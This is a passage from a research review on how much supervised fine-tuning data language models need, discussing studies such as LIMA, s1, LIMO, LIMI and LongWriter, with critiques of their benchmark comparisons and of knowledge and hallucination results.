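MBPP is a set of about 1,000 short Python problems for beginners. Scores peaked at around 10,000 selected examples and then declined, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the decline to low-quality exercises in the collection. But training on the full collection still gave slightly higher scores than training on 10,000 random examples on both tests where they report the comparison. The selected examples beat the full collection by four problems on HumanEval, which is too few to show that more data is harmful.

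The first 10,000 examples made the biggest difference, adding 21 points on HumanEval+ even when chosen at random. They added only about 2 points on MBPP, a beginners' programming test. If they had taught the model a lot about programming, its MBPP score would probably have risen more, so part of the gain on HumanEval+ may come from learning how to respond to that test's prompts.

#### The same problems with different solutions

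Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*, show how much the way an answer is written can matter. They tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 2,600 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, once with solutions written by people and once with solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Both sets had passed correctness checks. They also trained the model on larger datasets from other sources.

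| Training data | Examples | HumanEval | MBPP | New LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, human solutions | 2,600 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 10.9 |
| LeetCode, model solutions | 2,600 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
| OpenThoughts | 19,900 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 16.4 |
| Magicoder OSS-Instruct | 75,100 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 12.9 |
| Magicoder Evol-Instruct | 111,100 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 13.7 |

Training on the model's solutions led to a HumanEval score 24 points higher than training on the human ones, a difference of 40 problems. Correct code was therefore not enough to make a good training example. Xia and colleagues note that human solutions often have few comments and little explanation. The larger Qwen model's answers may also have been easier for a smaller model from the same family to imitate.

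Xia and colleagues conclude that small-scale SFT mainly develops basic programming skills, because the model did poorly on harder problems. It also did poorly on them after training on most of the larger datasets. Of 256 recent LeetCode problems, the model solved 32 after training on 2,600 model-written solutions, 35 after training on 111,100 examples, and 42 after training on fewer than 20,000 OpenThoughts examples. In these results, the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

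#### Gains from millions of examples

Scores on short functions can keep improving with very large datasets. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) built a set of 5 million synthetic Python exercises. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 77.8% on HumanEval+ after training on a random 500,000 of them and 84.1% after training on all 5 million. Ten times the data multiplied the score by 1.08, close to the 1.10 for Llama-3 8B, although the model and data differed. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) also reports steady gains with a smaller dataset. After training on 25,000 synthetic examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model phi-2 rose from 40.9% to 51.8% on HumanEval+.

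Some of Ahmad and colleagues' other comparisons used the same amount of data but changed what was in it. The HumanEval+ scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 500,000 whose solutions failed all their tests | 75.3 |
| 500,000 at random | 77.8 |
| 500,000 whose solutions passed all their tests | 78.4 |
| 500,000 given top marks by a model judge | 80.5 |
| 2 million with the task presented as code to complete | 74.4 |
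| 2 million with the task described in ordinary language | 79.9 |

Solutions that failed every test were nearly as useful as those that passed. This is surprising even though a model wrote the tests and got some wrong, which means the failing solutions were not necessarily bad code. Wording the tasks in ordinary language had a larger effect, raising the score by 5.5 points, even though HumanEval presents its tasks as code.

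Larger datasets have improved results on programming contests, which leave more room for improvement than short functions. *X-Coder* (2026) reports results on LiveCodeBench, which collects new contest problems to reduce the chance that a model has already seen them. Accuracy rose steadily from 43.7% with 32,000 training tasks to 62.7% with 200,000. New tasks helped more than extra solutions to old ones. Training on 64,000 tasks with one solution each worked better than 16,000 with four each, which worked better than 8,000 with eight. Dong and colleagues' mathematics set had about fifteen solutions per question, which may be one reason the 33B model gained so little from the last hundred thousand examples.

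*OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) used solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and found no plateau in LiveCodeBench scores between 25,000 and 736,000 examples. Its successor, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), increased the number of examples from 737,000 to 2.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model improved more in relative terms than the larger ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model seemed to be nearing the point where more solutions to the same types of problem would no longer help.

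## Can a few examples teach long outputs, long reasoning and agent tasks?

Improving a model on short mathematics and coding problems usually takes many thousands of examples, yet several studies report large gains on much longer tasks from a thousand or fewer. These tasks are long in different ways. A report or story is a long text that the model has to keep organized. A competition mathematics problem may have a one-number answer but need a long chain of reasoning to reach it. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line, takes a long series of actions and has to respond to the result of each one.

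### Six examples of structured text

In preliminary experiments by Zhou and colleagues, LIMA answered many prompts well but was unreliable when the user specified the answer's structure, such as a summary in bullet points. They added six training examples with formatting constraints. One was a product page with sections called "Highlights", "About the Product" and "How to Use", and another turned an article into questions and answers.

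The paper prints the model's answers to two prompts, with and without the six examples. The first prompt asked for a bullet-point summary of a news story about American jobs. Without the examples, the model continued the story and added a quotation from the politician Nancy Pelosi. With them, it listed the main points. The second prompt asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts. Without the examples, the model wrote an executive summary, listed a different set of parts and never produced the plan. With them, it wrote all five parts under the requested headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

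A base model would also continue the news story, so this failure fits the idea that tuning selects a format. The evidence is thin, though, because Zhou and colleagues tried only "a few questions" and reported no scores. The experiment also tested structure more than length, since the 2,048-token cut-off kept LIMA from seeing any answer longer than roughly 1,500 English words during SFT.

### Does SFT set a limit on length?

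In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and all eight stopped at around 2,000. The researchers suspected that the SFT data caused this limit, because the models had read far longer texts in pretraining. To test this, they filtered 180,000 general SFT examples to different maximum response lengths and tuned a separate copy of the base model GLM-4-9B on each filtered set.

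| Longest response allowed | Share of the data kept | Longest output after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two sets differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000, yet the longest output doubled. *WritingBench* (2025) later found that most models still stopped at about 3,000 tokens.

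To get longer examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph and then write each paragraph with the earlier ones as input. They added 6,000 of these texts, mostly 2,000 to 10,000 words long, to the 180,000 general examples. The tuned models could write texts of 10,000 to 20,000 words. On a scale where 100 means exactly the requested length and 0 means less than a third of it, GLM-4-9B's score on requests for at least 4,000 words rose from 0 to 80.3.

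Long examples alone were not enough. Bai and colleagues also tried 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, paired with instructions that a model wrote to fit them. The tuned model still scored 0 on the longest requests. They blame messy web text and instructions unlike those of real users.

The fit between request and response also mattered in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024). They found that 71% of the 6,000 LongWriter prompts didn't mention a length, and that another prompt asked for 50,000 words but came with a response of about 16,000. They kept only the 666 examples whose responses were close to the requested length, and used them to tune Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned for chat.

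| Training data added | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 85.9 |
| All 6,000 long examples and 6,000 general ones | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| All 6,000 long examples and 180,000 general ones | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| 666 filtered examples | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| 666 filtered examples and 13,000 general ones | 75.6 | 83.4 |

The filtered examples worked much better than the full set, partly because Chen and colleagues filtered them with the same formula that the test uses to score length. The GPT-4o judge also scored every tuned version's writing somewhat lower than the untuned model's.

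#### Longer texts without longer examples

Some of the limit on output length seems to come from a tendency to stop early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model picks its next token without changing its weights. The method blocks the end-of-text token and stock closing phrases until the last section, and makes the next section's title more probable once the current section is long enough. When asked for a story in 100 sections, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct normally wrote 445 words, but wrote 15,651 with this method. A model judge gave both versions the same quality score, 86.7%.

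The method supplies some of the organization, since it determines how many sections there are and when each one starts. But the model could evidently fill those sections without being tuned on longer examples.

The Llama-3.1-8B version of LongWriter averaged 6,320 words on the same task and completed 45 of the 100 sections. Its length varied widely over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average, and its quality score, 66.7%, was the lowest of any model tested. He and colleagues report that such unstable outputs mostly ended early or fell into repetition. A model trained to write more can still fail to control what it writes. In a version of the task with 500 sections, 100 sections had to meet conditions such as containing a given keyword, and no model met them in more than 40. The models in these tests mostly date from 2024 and early 2025.

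Reinforcement learning can also lengthen texts, without example responses. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B by rewarding its own responses for suitable length, good writing and the right format. The paper compared this training with SFT on ShareGPT and LongWriter's 6,000 texts, using Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses against other models into a single score.

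| Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base model | 964 | 1,221 |
| The same, after 30 billion more tokens of pretraining | 971 | 1,447 |

The extra pretraining, mainly on books, reports and academic papers, barely helped the SFT version. Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of its fine-tuning examples limited it. Reinforcement learning still needed human judgements, because the reward for good writing was based on preferences that people had labelled.

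### Long reasoning from a thousand traces

A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before its answer. In early 2025, two studies reported strong results in competition mathematics after SFT on 1,000 traces or fewer.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Gemini reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then chose 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

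They also introduced budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons. The software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning to make the model stop, or blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after "Wait", and corrected its answer to three. Blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops.

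The table compares s1 with its starting model and with other models tuned on reasoning traces. AIME is a difficult American school competition, MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
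| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32B model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Tuning raised s1's score from 8 correct answers to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The gain on MATH500 is better evidence because it is 43 more correct answers out of 500 problems.

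Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 817 examples in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that were also difficult for much stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Ye and colleagues compare these scores with 6.5% and 59.2% for earlier SFT on about a hundred times as much data. That comparison makes LIMO's gain look too large, since Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on AIME for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with no added traces.

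#### Does a larger set still help?

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on all 59,000 traces gave no substantial gain over their chosen 1,000. But choosing 1,000 at random, only for length, or only for diversity lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. Training on the full set was therefore better than training on a thousand badly chosen examples.

Comparing the other models in the table doesn't reliably show the effect of dataset size, because different models generated their traces. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B each used 17,000 traces, yet their AIME scores are 20 points apart. Still, the model tuned on 800,000 traces did best on all three tests, and it beat s1 by much more on AIME (15.9 points) than on MATH500 (1.3 points). Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

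*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* found a similar pattern within AIME. Between 500 and 1,000 traces were enough for medium-difficulty problems. On hard problems, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of traces and levelled off at about 65%. All the models struggled with the hardest problems. Whether a thousand traces seem to be enough therefore depends on the difficulty of the test.

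### Seventy-eight records of agent work

For agents, a training example is a trajectory, which records the model's reasoning, its tool use, the results and any feedback from the user. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 78 trajectories for *LIMI*. Sixty began with requests from professional developers and researchers, and 18 with requests that GPT-5 wrote from real code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students then worked through each task with GPT-5 in a command-line environment, trying again until they succeeded.

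The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. Although the tasks are few, their trajectories total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples.

Xiao and colleagues used the trajectories to tune GLM-4.5, a released model with 355 billion parameters. For comparison, they tuned the same model on three other sets of agent data. Their main test was AgencyBench, which has ten long tasks in software development and research. They also tested the models on seven measures from other benchmarks for tool use, coding and scientific computing. Their published averages combine these seven with three AgencyBench scores, so the last column gives the averages of the seven alone.

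| Data added to GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | Published average | Average without AgencyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 42.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 45.6 |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 | 39.2 | 43.5 |
| Coding-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 32.4 |

LIMI's main result is an average score of 57.2% for a model tuned on 78 trajectories, compared with 40.9% for one tuned on 10,000 other examples. The 57.2% appears to be an error, because the LIMI model's ten scores average 54.0%, while averaging the scores of the other four versions in the same way gives their published figures. Without AgencyBench, the LIMI model averages 7.6 points higher than the model tuned on 10,000 examples and only 3.5 points higher than untuned GLM-4.5.

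LIMI's result is still impressive, since training on two sets about a hundred times larger made the model worse on the outside benchmarks. But training on the 260 CC-Bench trajectories sharply lowered the AgencyBench score, so using few examples is not an advantage in itself. Much of the difference must come from what the examples contain and how closely they match the test.

LIMI's examples closely match AgencyBench, covering the same two fields and using the same command-line environment. LIMI illustrates its user requests with a five-part request to build the board game Gomoku, from drawing the board to programming an opponent. One of AgencyBench's ten tasks is nearly identical. If a request this similar was among the 78 examples, the score partly reflects training on a near-copy of a test task.

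Xiao and colleagues repeated the seven outside measures without the command-line environment. LIMI averaged about 50% and untuned GLM-4.5 48.7%, both higher than with the tools. The researchers credit the tools with raising LIMI's average by 7.2 points, but that figure compares an average that includes AgencyBench with one that does not. Tuning raised the average by about one point without the tools and 3.5 points with them, which suggests that it mainly taught GLM-4.5 to cope with this environment.

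#### Repairing real software

In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, Huawei's CodeArts Model Team (2026) applied the idea to larger software projects. The team collected trajectories of agents working on real GitHub issues. A simple statistical model discarded the least promising trajectories, and a language model then scored shorter segments of the rest. For SFT, the team used only the parts that this process, called STITCH, selected as valuable.

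For Python, the team tuned four released models on 752 examples and compared STITCH with ordinary rejection sampling. It tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real issues that require the agent to find and fix a fault in an existing project.

| Starting model | Parameters | Before tuning | Rejection sampling | STITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Instruct | 30 billion | 26.6 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
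| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 42.2 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 73.8 | 72.8 | 75.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 |

The weakest model, which was also the smallest, gained 16.8 points, while the two strongest gained about two points each. Some of the smallest model's gain came from becoming much more likely to write commands that would run and to submit its finished work. The team suspects that the strongest models were already close to the limit of this benchmark.

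Results in another language support that explanation. ArkTS, which Huawei developed for HarmonyOS apps, resembles the common language TypeScript but has stricter rules, and models have little public ArkTS code to learn from. After tuning on 924 ArkTS examples, GLM-4.7 produced apps that compiled for 61.3% of 168 requests, up from 42.8%. The share that also displayed what the user had asked for rose from 31.5% to 44.1%. The same model had gained only 1.6 points in Python. Many of its original ArkTS errors came from using one TypeScript pattern that ArkTS forbids, and a few hundred examples can correct that kind of error.

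### The case for a small elicitation set

Ye and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why so few examples might be enough. They argue that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from a small set if pretraining has already supplied the relevant knowledge and the examples show the model how to use it, with enough room to work through a problem at length. The number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is, and a harder task need not require more of them. On this view, LIMA was possible two years earlier because conversation needed only general knowledge, while LIMO required models with far more mathematics in their pretraining and the practice of reasoning at length.

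The results support this argument. A thousand traces cannot contain much of the mathematics needed for unfamiliar competition problems, yet s1 solved almost twice as many AIME problems as its starting model. Its science score also rose, although most of the questions in the original pool were mathematical. Only 53.6% of the answers in s1's training set were correct, which should have seriously hurt its performance if it had mainly been learning facts and solutions from its examples. It seems more likely that the traces taught it to keep working, try alternatives and check its results.

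Previous tuning had not brought out this performance either. Alibaba's Qwen team had tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on more than a million SFT examples and then used reinforcement learning, but the model solved only 8 of the 30 AIME problems before it was tuned on a thousand suitable examples. The CodeArts team argues that a small set of suitable examples can do the same for agents, provided the model already understands code and can use tools.

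### Most of the starting models were already assistants

The million earlier examples also limit what s1 can show. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) infers from s1 that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment shows only that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights had changed a lot since pretraining, needed little further training to gain that ability. Muennighoff and colleagues call this model their "base model", which makes the difference easy to miss.

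Write *M* for a base model, *D* for the large amount of tuning its developers have already done, and *d* for a small set of new examples. LIMO, s1, LIMI and the CodeArts study compare

*M* + *D* with *M* + *D* + *d*.

The claim that a base model needs only a thousand examples is about *M* + *d*, which none of these comparisons measures. The earlier tuning may have taught the model to follow instructions, set out calculations, call tools and recognize when a task is finished, so the small set could be used to teach whatever was still missing.

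| Study | New examples | Starting model | Already tuned as an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, structured text | 6, added to the rest of LIMA | LLaMA 65B | No |
| Bai and colleagues | 6,000 long and 180,000 general | GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 666 long and 13,000 general | Chat versions of Qwen2 and GLM-4 | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes |
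| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 78 | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air | Yes |
| The CodeArts team | 391 to 924 per language | Four released models | Yes |

These studies are good evidence that a developer who can download a capable assistant may need only a few hundred examples to make it reason for longer or work in a particular tool environment. The starting model still has a large effect on the result. After training on LIMI's 78 trajectories, GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0% to 34.3% on AgencyBench, but the larger GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% without the added data.

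Leaving out *D* can also make a method seem to need less training than it does. Chen and colleagues report matching LongWriter with under 4% of its training. They tuned the chat version of GLM-4-9B on about 14,000 examples for two epochs, while Bai and colleagues had tuned the base version on 186,000 for four. But the 4% figure doesn't include the extensive tuning the chat version had already had. Chen and colleagues accept that starting from a base model would take more general data.

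These results don't rule out that a thousand traces might also work well on a base model. Qwen2.5 base models already answer questions without any SFT, and Wu and colleagues taught one to write at length without example responses. Tuning matching base and instruction-tuned models on the same traces would test this. The only result in the table that combines a true base model with a small dataset is LIMA's trial of six formatting examples, which concerned the layout of fairly short answers.

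## What happens on knowledge-heavy benchmarks?

A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have failed to recall it, use it, or give the answer in the form the test requires. One question from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* asks who the father is of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. To answer it, a model must have stored the fact that the song was Miley Cyrus's "Flowers", recall that fact, and then identify her father, Billy Ray Cyrus. A thousand tuning examples can't contain many of the facts that MMLU tests, but they can affect how a model recalls facts, uses them and formats its answers.

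A model can fail to recall an answer that was in its pretraining data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models on factual questions, then repeated the test with, in the prompt, passages from the models' own pretraining data that contained the answers. On one set of questions, accuracy rose 4.4-fold for the smallest model and 2.6-fold for the largest. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a different failure, in which models take a shortcut to a wrong conclusion even though, when asked separately, they can recall the facts they needed.

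### LIMA's examples on benchmarks and before a judge

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tested LIMA's data on both kinds of evaluation. They tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open base models from MosaicML, on either LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples or MosaicML's own larger sets. The larger set was Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) for the 7B model and Instruct-v3 (56,200 examples) for the 30B model. Instruct-v3 includes mathematics, database queries and questions about long passages. They also tried small random samples of the Instruct sets, alone and combined with LIMA's data.

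The benchmarks came from MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a collection of more than 30 tests. The collection corrects each score for guessing:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

An accuracy of 30% on a test with four options therefore counts as only 0.067. The table shows the average score over five categories, the scores for two of them, and plain accuracy on MMLU, which is part of the world knowledge category.

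| Training data | Average | World knowledge | Reading comprehension | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: none (base model) | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.380 | 28.0% |
| 7B: LIMA | 0.341 | 0.373 | 0.372 | 29.0% |
| 7B: 5,000 from Instruct-v1 | 0.356 | 0.381 | 0.417 | 31.7% |
| 7B: the same 5,000 and LIMA | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.407 | 30.8% |
| 7B: all of Instruct-v1 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.434 | 31.6% |
| 30B: none (base model) | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.484 | 48.3% |
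| 30B: LIMA | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.456 | 46.8% |
| 30B: 1,000 from Instruct-v3 | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.582 | 48.1% |
| 30B: the same 1,000 and LIMA | 0.452 | 0.495 | 0.512 | 48.5% |
| 30B: all of Instruct-v3 | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.602 | 50.2% |

LIMA's examples raised the average score at both model sizes, but by less than the Instruct examples did. But on LIMA's 300 test prompts, GPT-4 chose the LIMA-tuned 30B model over the one tuned on all of Instruct-v3 in 60.7% of comparisons, and over the one tuned on 1,000 Instruct examples in 79.5%. The LIMA models tended to write longer answers with bullet points.

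Jha and colleagues conclude that mixing the two kinds of data gives good results on both evaluations. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model tuned on the mixture to the 7B model tuned only on LIMA 65.1% of the time. For the 30B models, the figure was 46.7%. On the benchmarks, though, adding LIMA to the 1,000 Instruct-v3 examples lowered the 30B model's average from 0.466 to 0.452, mostly because reading comprehension got worse.

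### Was the missing ability knowledge?

The 30B model tuned on LIMA scored lower overall than the one tuned on all of Instruct-v3 only because of reading comprehension, in which the passage supplies the facts. The LIMA model had the highest world knowledge score of all, and it scored 0.009 higher than the Instruct-v3 model on average across the four categories other than reading comprehension. About three quarters of the text in Instruct-v3 comes from datasets built around long passages, so the model tuned on it had far more training on this kind of task.

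LIMA fell short because of what its thousand examples contained, not because there were too few of them. A random 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 did about as well as all 56,200.

Results in the knowledge category were mixed. After tuning on LIMA, the 30B model lost 1.5 points on MMLU but gained 5.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where it beat every other version. The 7B model trailed the Instruct-v1 version on world knowledge, but all the 7B versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

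Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because Jha and colleagues trained each model once and chose its checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they reported.

### Why another study found a gain

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, reported a more favourable result. Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA averaged 55.9% on four benchmarks used to compare open models, compared with 53.1% for the base model. They present this as a contrast with *LIMIT*, but Jha and colleagues had also found that LIMA improved on the base model. The negative finding in *LIMIT* came from comparing LIMA with the Instruct datasets, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. Their large dataset was Alpaca, which barely improved on the base model, and they mistakenly say that *LIMIT* used it too.

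The choice of benchmarks also favoured LIMA. None of the four benchmarks tests reading comprehension, where LIMA had done worst. Zhao and colleagues left out GSM8K because all their models did very badly on it. They also left out HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of a short text, because some of LIMA's wikiHow examples appear in it. Leaving out HellaSwag worked against LIMA, though, and *LIMIT* included it.

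An average over four benchmarks can also rise without much change in what a model knows. The paper's table of individual benchmark scores omits the LIMA model but includes a similar one, which Zhao and colleagues tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses after GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten them.

| Benchmark | Base model | 1,000 rewritten examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 53.0 | 56.7 | +3.7 |
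| MMLU | 46.6 | 46.8 | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.0 | 49.6 | +10.6 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | 73.7 | 72.5 | −1.3 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.4 | +3.3 |

TruthfulQA accounts for about four fifths of the net gain, while scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, barely changed. A model can improve on TruthfulQA by repeating fewer common misconceptions, without learning anything new. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that all their models have the same factual knowledge and that tuning affects how well they apply it.

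Differences between the base models could add to the disagreement. Before tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 46.6% on MMLU and MPT-7B only 28.0%, so the Llama model had much more knowledge for tuning to bring out.

Prompt format matters as well. Jha and colleagues put ten in-context examples in most test prompts, and these examples show even a base model how to answer. For multiple-choice questions, their software compared the probability the model assigned to each option, so the model didn't have to write anything. Tuning that teaches a format therefore has little room to raise scores. Neither study varied these choices, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

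### A hundred recent events

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* introduces Facts100 to separate missing knowledge from trouble using it. The set covers 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. Each event has a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. The second step usually relies on an older fact that the model could have learned in pretraining.

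The team compared the base model with a version tuned on LIMA and another tuned for multi-step reasoning. The reasoning version learned from about 2,700 question-and-answer examples to state the relevant event and then work through the steps. These examples contained no news from after the cutoff. The team then supplied the events in the prompt or trained the models on them through further SFT.

| Model | How it got the events | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
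|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not supplied | 8 | 12 |
| Tuned for multi-step reasoning | Not supplied | 32 | 27 |
| Base | In the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Tuned on LIMA | In the prompt | 58 | 48 |
| Tuned for multi-step reasoning | In the prompt | 86 | 71 |
| Base | Further SFT | 65 | 37 |
| Tuned for multi-step reasoning | Further SFT | 81 | 55 |

When the prompt includes the event, answering a direct question takes little more than reading, yet the base model answered only 49 of 100. Some of these failures probably concern the form of the answer, because the grader, GPT-4o, had instructions to reject responses that discussed the question without answering it. The model tuned on LIMA's examples did slightly better, with 58, but on 100 questions that difference could be chance. The 28-point gap between the LIMA model and the multi-step one is too large to be chance.

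The multi-step model's advantage seems to come mainly from finding and stating the event. Its score on two-step questions was 83% of its score on direct ones, the same ratio as for the LIMA model. If it had been much better at the second step, its score should have dropped less than the LIMA model's. This is only a rough check, because a model can sometimes get the two-step question right and the direct one wrong.

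The team concludes that LIMA-style tuning is not effective at introducing new knowledge. But the LIMA model had the new knowledge in its prompt, so its score measures how well it could read and use a fact rather than learn one. The comparison also doesn't show that a thousand examples are too few, because the multi-step set was nearly three times as large as LIMA and its examples closely resembled the test.

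### Long answers and invented facts

In open-ended answers, a model can keep writing after it runs out of facts, a problem that multiple-choice tests hide. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that Llama-2-7B, after being tuned on LIMA, often began with correct information and then invented details to fill out the answer. LIMA's responses are long and thorough, and the model learned to write at that length whether or not it had enough facts.

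Ghosh and colleagues then had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's responses and tuned the same base model on the shortened versions. The new model's answers had less depth, but they were more factual and more helpful, and four expert evaluators found fewer made-up claims in them. The number of examples was the same, so response length was at least part of the problem.

The paper also compares ordinary SFT, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA mainly changed how sentences began, while full tuning changed word choices throughout. GPT-4 rated models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual than models fully tuned on 326,000. On medical questions, a LoRA model tuned on general instructions beat one fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

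Many of the invented phrases seem to have come from the tuning data. When someone asked for the largest and shortest English words, one fully tuned model used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 invented phrases from fully tuned models to a training example on a related idea, compared with 13.9% of 500 invented phrases from LoRA-tuned models.

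Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning fails to add knowledge or skills and that full tuning degrades what the model has. This conclusion is too broad, given the steady gains in mathematics from SFT, and they accept that datasets for specific tasks may behave differently. Their settings may also have put full tuning at a disadvantage. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, for both methods. It was five times the rate Zhao and colleagues used to tune the same base model on LIMA, although Ghosh and colleagues trained for fewer epochs.

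### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on one likely cause of invented facts: SFT that trains a model to state facts it didn't learn in pretraining. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions such as "Where is Benedict located?"

They first tested whether the base model knew each answer. They put the question to it with ten different sets of four in-context examples. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave four categories:

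- **Highly known:** the most probable answer is always correct.
- **Maybe known:** it is sometimes correct.
- **Weakly known:** it is never correct, but some random samples are.
- **Unknown:** no answer is ever correct.

They then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on test questions that had nothing to do with them. A linear formula fits the results well (r² = 0.86):

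accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 points. The measured loss was almost exactly that, from 43.0% when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

After 50 epochs of tuning only on facts it didn't know, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the highly known questions, all of which it had reliably answered before tuning.

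When training stopped early, usually after five to ten epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoint from the same range of epochs. That may have partly protected LIMA, but its long answers differ so much from these short ones that the comparison is only rough.

The experiment both supports and weakens the superficial alignment hypothesis. Tuning was a poor way to add facts, as the hypothesis predicts. But the choice of facts affected how well the model used what it already knew. Training only on "maybe known" facts led to 69.9% accuracy on other "maybe known" questions, compared with 60.1% after training on "highly known" facts. The answers had the same format in both cases, so format can't explain the difference.

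### What later studies confirmed and corrected

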